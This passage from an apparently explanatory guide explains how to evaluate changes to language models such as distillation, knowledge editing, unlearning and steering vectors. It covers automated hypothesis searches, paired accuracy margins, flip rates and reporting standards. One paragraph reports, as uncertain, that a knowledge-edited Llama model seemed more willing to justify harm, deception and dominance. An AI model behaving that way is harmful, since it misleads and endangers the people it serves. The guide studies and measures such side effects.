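Step 6 uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, as Ong and colleagues did. It sorts the p-values of all *M* hypotheses from smallest to largest and gives the one in position *i* a limit of 5% × *i*/*M*. It then accepts the hypothesis with the last p-value that is within its limit, and all those before it. With 135 hypotheses, the limit is 0.04% for the first and 4% for the 108th. If 108 hypotheses are accepted, on average at most about five of them should be false.

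### Tests with a known difference

Pope and colleagues tested the method on changes they had made themselves. They instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, then compared it with the same model without the instruction. For each persona, they searched 35 groups of prompts about other personas.

In every run, at least one group led to a hypothesis that described the persona correctly. Nearly all groups produced a hypothesis that passed the blind test, but on average 65% produced one that described the persona correctly. The hypotheses that missed the persona still had an average AUC of 0.90, because they described related but less specific traits. A hypothesis can therefore help tell two models apart without identifying the change that caused the difference.

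This was also a fairly easy test, because Pope and colleagues chose personas that show up clearly in ordinary text, and because an explicit instruction usually changes a model's responses more than a small edit does.

### Distillation, knowledge editing and unlearning

They then compared three real interventions with their baselines, using three sets of prompts. The first asks whether the model would say certain statements about personality and values. The second contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and the third contains the openings of sentences from Wikipedia for the model to complete. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs, with their average AUC:

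| Intervention | Personality statements (135 tested) | Misconceptions (15 tested) | Sentence openings (50 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108, AUC 0.74 | 12.7, AUC 0.71 | 25.3, AUC 0.70 |
| Knowledge editing | 41, AUC 0.63 | 12.7, AUC 0.71 | 37.3, AUC 0.71 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 0.7, AUC 0.58 | 10, AUC 0.59 |

Unlearning seems to have had the smallest effects on these prompts. It had the fewest findings even though the blind test was most sensitive for it, with 400 responses per hypothesis, compared with 200 for knowledge editing and 120 for distillation. Because of these different sample sizes, the numbers of hypotheses aren't strictly comparable.

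**Reasoning distillation** is fine-tuning on the written reasoning of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. As expected from its training, the distilled Llama-3.1-8B analysed prompts step by step and wandered off the subject less. It also more often described itself as an AI without personal goals, supported human supervision and rejected harmful statements. These off-target effects were welcome, though nobody had set out to teach them. Pope and colleagues suggest that the model picked up these habits from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, because human feedback had shaped DeepSeek-R1's behaviour.

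**Knowledge editing** changed ten facts in Llama-3-8B, one after another. Pope and colleagues first ran a conventional test, which measures the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token when the model is asked whether it agrees with a statement. These probabilities barely changed, but the model's free responses changed in several ways. The edited model often drifted into politics or human rights in Belarus, Albania or the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures from those places. It also tended to treat a prompt as a questionnaire, replying with rating scales and diagnostic labels.

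One of the ten facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edits used structured questions. Both the subject and the format seem to have carried over into unrelated responses.

The yes-or-no test missed these changes for two reasons. First, two models can both begin with "Yes" and then justify it quite differently. On the personality statements, 41 hypotheses passed even though the yes-or-no scores had hardly changed. Second, the test contained no sentence-completion prompts, on which about 75% of the hypotheses passed, compared with 30% on the personality statements.

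A third theme, more worrying but less certain, is that the edited model seemed more willing to justify harm, deception and dominance over others. The themes come from a language model's summary of individual hypotheses, and Pope and colleagues tested the hypotheses but not the themes. Anyone planning to use the edited model should test for this change separately before accepting or dismissing the finding.

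**Unlearning** was meant to make Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter. When given sentence openings to complete, mostly about real people and subjects, the changed model left blanks, repeated the prompt, gave vague replies or assigned people the wrong roles more often than the original. The effect was mild. Even with the best hypothesis, the blind test would rank a pair of responses correctly only about 64% of the time (AUC 0.644).

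### What a search can miss

The unlearning result depended entirely on the choice of prompts. Someone who used only the 135 groups of personality statements would have found nothing and might have concluded that the intervention had no side effects. The damage appeared only when the model completed sentences about particular people and things, which is closer to what it had been trained to forget. The section on setting up a comparison recommends prompts closely related to the target for known risks, and they are just as important in an open search.

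This method is also likely to miss rare behaviour. If a changed model insults the user in one response out of 1,000, a sample of 20 responses has a 2% chance of including an insult, so the first language model would almost never propose it as a difference. Pope and colleagues also limited responses to 112 tokens and tested single replies, so they could not detect changes that develop over a long answer or a conversation.

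A hypothesis can pass even if parts of it are false. Suppose the hypothesis is that the changed model is more formal, more cautious and less accurate. If it is only more formal, that difference may be enough to identify the model, and the whole hypothesis passes. The evaluator should split such a hypothesis into its parts and test each separately.

At about nine cents per hypothesis, the 200 hypotheses for one intervention cost around $18, not counting the original responses. That is cheap enough to run a search first and then add whatever it finds to a fixed list of checks. For instance, developers could track the drift towards Albania by counting how often the country appears in responses to prompts that don't mention it, and repeat the count after every later edit.

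## Combine the measures into one verdict

The evaluator has to read several measures together, because no single number can show whether an intervention worked, preserved the model's abilities and left everything else unchanged. These measures often seem to conflict.

### A constructed evaluation of a steering vector

Suppose a developer builds a steering vector to stop a chat model agreeing with users' mistakes. The developer tests the model with and without the vector and gets these results, all of them invented for this example:

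| Measure | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the agreeing answer when the user is wrong | 60% | 35% |
| Accuracy on 2,000 questions | 71.0% | 70.8% (62 gains, 66 losses) |
| 95% interval for the change in accuracy | – | −1.3 to +0.9 points |
| Total variation on unrelated prompts | 0.002 (noise floor) | 0.03 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2% | 6% |
| Average number of distinct answers in 20 samples | 11 | 7 |

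**Agreement.** With the vector, the model agrees with far fewer mistakes, as intended. But a vector that made the model disagree with everyone would produce the same fall. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in Llama-3-8B by testing both sides of each topic, such as a prompt claiming that the Earth is flat and another claiming that it is round. On topics where the unsteered model agreed with both sides, such as cats and dogs, steering cut agreement by 89%. But it also cut agreement with correct scientific statements by up to 20%. Testing only the false statements would have missed this, because the unsteered model already agreed with fewer than 6% of them.

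The developer therefore needs a matching set of prompts in which the user is right. The vector may also have just made the word "disagree" more likely. To check for this kind of bias, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) repeats its test with the options in the opposite order. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the vector with a constant added directly to the logit of one answer label. If the constant works just as well, the vector may only be a bias towards that label.

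**Accuracy.** The interval excludes a loss above 2 points but not one above 1 point. The model passes if the developer set a 2-point margin before the test, but the test is too small to show whether it meets a 1-point margin. At this flip rate (6.4%), excluding a 1-point loss would take about 3,800 questions if the observed fall stayed at 0.2 points. An 80% chance of passing would take about 7,800 if the true fall is 0.2 points. The developer should fix the new total in advance, because adding questions until the model passes makes a wrong pass more likely.

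A total variation of 0.03 is fifteen times the noise floor, so the vector also affects prompts that contain no mistake. In a compressed model, this value would imply token flips at about 3% of positions, but that conversion is untested for steering. The value is a reason to sort the prompts by total variation and read the responses to those at the top, but it isn't enough on its own to reject the vector.

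The rise in refusals is stronger evidence if it was measured on more requests. With 50 requests, refusals rise from one to three, which could easily be chance. With 500, they rise from 10 to 30. When *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran unchanged models with greedy decoding, 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped, in nearly equal numbers each way. Such noise could flip about 20 of 500 verdicts, but it probably wouldn't make nearly all of them new refusals.

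The developer should then run both models on several hundred new harmless requests and read every new refusal. Some may be corrections, such as "No, that's not right", that the scoring program mistook for refusals. The developer should also test harmful requests, since steering can raise one refusal rate while lowering the other.

The fall from 11 to 7 distinct answers may be harmless if the missing answers were mistakes copied from the user. The developer should draw two sets of 20 samples from the baseline to see how much the count varies by chance, then check how many of the missing answers were acceptable. The test also needs open-ended prompts that state no opinion, such as a request for café names. If the count falls on those prompts too, users are losing variety for no benefit.

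At this stage, a fair verdict is that the vector reduces agreement with users' mistakes and lowers accuracy by less than 2 points on questions like these. It won't be ready for release until larger tests have resolved the questions about refusals and narrower answers.

The developer should also try weaker settings and simply prompting the model to correct mistakes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the best prompting method without causing larger side effects on average. But that average gives eleven side effects equal weight, and the methods ranked differently on different side effects. A developer who cares mainly about refusals might choose a different method,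 so the verdict should keep the measures separate.

### When the measures disagree

**High divergence with few answer flips** may mean that the baseline had wide top margins, or that probability moved between tokens unrelated to the answers. Felicio proves that the top choice at a position can change only if total variation there is at least half the top margin. With a margin of 0.6, for example, a total variation below 0.3 cannot change the top choice.

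The next test is to calculate total variation over the answer options alone. If it is small, the change is probably in wording or format, and the text at the positions with the highest divergence should confirm this. If it is large, the evaluator should sample answers at the temperature that users will have, because greedy decoding hides the change.

**Many flips with flat accuracy** is a common pattern. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those. The median flip rate across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others.

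The flips may come from the intervention, from noise, or from mismatched evaluation settings. Singh changed only the evaluation settings on one small, unmodified model, and this flipped 0.84 to 1.59 times as many answers as quantization had on average. The evaluator should check that the settings match and rerun the baseline. If the flips remain well above the noise floor, the evaluator should split gains and losses by subject, because overall accuracy can stay the same while it rises in algebra, for example, and falls in law.

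Someone choosing between two compressed versions also needs to repeat the compression. Singh applied two 4-bit methods five times each, using different samples of calibration text, which the methods use to decide how to round the weights. In 5 of 8 comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the sample.

**Low average divergence with a large change on a few prompts** suggests a narrow intervention, such as a knowledge edit or conditional steering. If total variation is 0.002 on 990 prompts and 0.80 on the other 10, the average is only 0.01. The evaluator should read the prompts with the highest divergence, write new ones like them, and run both models on the new prompts. If no prompt stands out, the set may contain none that the intervention affects, so it should include some close to the intervention's target.

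**A preference shift with intact capability** is the goal of a behavioural intervention, but the shift may also extend to cases where the old behaviour was right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B to keep its correct answers when a user objects without giving evidence. On questions about little-known subjects, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, while the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under this pressure fell by 41.6 points.

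But the model also became worse at accepting valid corrections. When it was wrong and the user offered real evidence as their own opinion, the share of answers it corrected fell by 15.7 points, compared with 3.4 points when the same evidence came as a reference note. The model had therefore mainly become less responsive to corrections from users. The next test for any such shift is a set of cases where the opposite choice is right. For the constructed vector, these cases would have users object to the model's answers both with and without evidence.

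### What a report must state

Singh proposes that any claim of equivalence should include the margin, a paired test at that margin, the flip rate, the number of questions required, and the answers to every question. He applies this to a comparison of two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths:

| | Usual report | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.28% and 73.70% | 74.28% and 73.70% |
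| Margin | Not given | 2 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | Not given | −2.24 to +1.34 points |
| Answers that flipped | Not given | 9.12% right to wrong, 8.54% wrong to right |
| Number of questions | 1,000 | 1,000, with 2,730 required |
| Individual answers | Not released | Released |

The usual report looks like a tie, but the fuller one makes clear that the test was too small to establish one.

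Other guidelines focus on the set-up. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering, calls for the model version and provider, sampling settings, exact prompts, number of runs, date and, where possible, random seed. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) has a similar list, and counts a replication as successful if the new estimates fall within margins set beforehand, even if individual outputs differ. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) adds the exact rule for scoring responses.

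Small omissions from a report can matter. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own study and found four results that depended on choices they had not documented, including how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable.

A report on an intervention needs some further details:

- How to reproduce the intervention. For steering, this means the vector, the layer, the strength and how the developer chose them. For quantization, it means the method, the number of bits and the calibration text.
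- The noise floor for each measure, from the same procedure as the main comparison.
- For any divergence, the formula and its direction, the text, the positions scored and the number of top tokens kept.
- Every off-target behaviour tested, including those that did not change. Readers need the full number of tests to allow for false alarms.
- The result that would have counted as failure, and when the evaluator decided on it.

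General guidance may not cover the last of these. For example, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

### The cheapest adequate set of measures

Evaluating **a compressed replacement** requires both models' answers to the same benchmark questions and a count of token flips on prompts from its intended use. The answers provide the gains, losses and paired interval. Felicio recommends also reporting total variation, separately for each kind of text, if readers will compare the figures with those in other reports.

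At least one task should require long responses, and the evaluator should count unfinished responses separately, because compressed reasoning models sometimes fail to stop. Running the baseline a second time on the same prompts shows how much the measures vary without the intervention.

**A behavioural change**, whether from steering or fine-tuning, needs a different set:

1. Measure the target behaviour both where the change is wanted and where it would be a mistake.
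2. Run one capability check with a margin set in advance.
3. Count refusals of harmless and harmful requests.
4. Search free responses for differences that nobody predicted, as Pope and colleagues did.
5. Repeat the target test with a control, such as a random vector of the same size or a copy fine-tuned on neutral examples.

Divergence is optional here. It helps the evaluator find prompts worth reading, but it is a poor pass criterion for an intervention meant to change the model.

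**If the evaluator can only sample from the models**, most measures of probability are unavailable. The evaluator can send both models the same prompts with the same settings, several times each, alternating between them so that any change on the server affects both. The same responses can be used for a two-sample test, for counts of refusals and distinct answers, and to search for unexpected differences. Comparing two halves of the baseline's responses gives the noise floor, which is the difference expected from sampling alone. A benchmark with several samples per question measures capability.

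*Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of faulty quantized models in public collections, records some warning signs that take little compute and also need only text. They include repeated six-word phrases, lines copied from the prompt and responses cut off by the length limit.

Even if these tests find no change, they may have missed a small one, just as the classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained failed to detect 8-bit quantization. Providers can withdraw an old model when they release its replacement, so anyone who depends on a hosted model should save a set of its responses beforehand.
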